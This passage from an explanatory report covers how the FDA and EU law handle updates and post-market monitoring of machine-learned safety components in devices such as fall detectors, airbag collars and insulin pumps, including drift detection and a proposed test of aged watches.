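| Protocol: evaluation | The tests and the results required to pass | At least ten points more sensitivity to slow falls, no more than two points less to hard ones, and at most ten false alerts per user-year |
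| Protocol: updating | How it will release the change, inform users and monitor the result | 1% of users first, and a return to the old version if alerts double |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks | More false alerts when people sit down heavily |

If the new version fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. This is a considerable strength, because the manufacturer must set the pass marks before seeing the results.

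The plan covers only failures that somebody expected. A manufacturer that had planned only for slow falls might later find that its fall detector works badly for people who use wheelchairs. Fixing this could require different data, different tests and perhaps a new intended use, none of which the plan would cover. Any plan can also help only after the manufacturer has discovered the problem.

In January 2025 the FDA published another document, which gives more attention to finding failures after sale. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes 67 pages of draft recommendations covering a device's whole life, from design to maintenance. The FDA encourages manufacturers to plan how they will collect data from devices in use, recognise a change in performance, correct it and tell users. *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm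 Hogan Lovells, describes a main target of this monitoring as drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data.

The FDA put the final version of the draft guidance on its "B-list" of planned guidance. In May 2026, 16 months after the draft's publication, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft. Even in a final version, the recommendations would not be binding, so a manufacturer could meet its legal duties in another way.

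### What EU law requires

The EU's main requirements for learned safety components don't yet apply to medical devices or protective equipment. They come from the AI Act of 2024, which treats a component as "high-risk" if it is a safety component of certain regulated products and the product needs assessment by an outside body. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the start for these products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The requirements apply to other high-risk AI, such as AI used in recruitment, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

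The amended law defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A learned airbag trigger fits both parts, and a dose controller fits at least the second. The provider determines the intended purpose, and the law excludes functions meant only for convenience or better performance. A company might therefore try to present a fall detector as a convenience, but this would be hard to argue if it also advertises that the watch calls an ambulance.

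From August 2028, manufacturers of high-risk components will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of their data, keep technical documents and logs, provide for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Human oversight will have to differ between devices, because a patient can review a dose but an airbag must inflate before the rider lands. The law also requires a plan for monitoring products after sale. The European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for this plan by 2 September 2027.

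A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type before the cut-off date can keep selling that type under the old rules as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption spares companies from certifying existing products again, but it may also discourage improvement. A manufacturer whose detector misses slow falls could leave it alone and stay exempt, or redesign it and have to meet all the new requirements. The effect on improvements will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change.

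Until 2028, the older laws on each type of product mainly govern how manufacturers find and correct failures after sale. EU medical device law requires manufacturers to collect information on devices in use and report serious incidents. The law on protective equipment, which covered the Hövding 3, requires less. Where the risks justify it, manufacturers have to test samples of products on sale, investigate complaints and keep a register of them.

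The arrangements for medical devices could change again before 2028. Machinery was exempted from direct application of most of the AI Act, but the legal news service Mondaq notes that medical devices were not, so their makers will probably have to follow two laws at once. The new regulation lets the Commission remove some duplicate requirements by 2 August 2027. The Commission had also proposed wider changes in December 2025. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify medical device law and amend the list that determines how the AI Act applies to each product.

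### Has monitoring caught a decline?

It is hard to find published examples of monitoring that caught a learned personal device becoming less accurate. Public criticism of the Hövding 3 collar came from users, a broadcaster and crash testers, and it isn't certain that the collar had a learned component. The recall of Tandem's insulin pumps followed reports of injuries and concerned an alarm that may not have been learned either. Google has published a false-call rate from its customers, but no figures showing how that rate changed over time.

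These devices may not deteriorate much, companies may find and correct declines without publishing anything, or nobody may have looked closely enough. A network whose weights never change can perform worse after a few years because the light sensor may age, the strap may stretch, or the watch may become popular with people unlike those in the training data.

Manufacturers can compare this year's signal strength, share of unusable readings and distribution of network scores with last year's, even if they don't know when emergencies occurred. A clear change would be a reason to investigate, but they still wouldn't know how many cardiac arrests the watch now misses. Stable averages can also hide a serious problem in a small group of users.

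A company could test for the effects of ageing hardware more directly by buying back watches after three years of wear and repeating the tourniquet test on them and on new ones. If sensitivity had fallen from 67% to 57%, about 370 simulated arrests with each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would share the weaknesses of every staged event, but it would take weeks instead of years and would not require real cardiac arrests.
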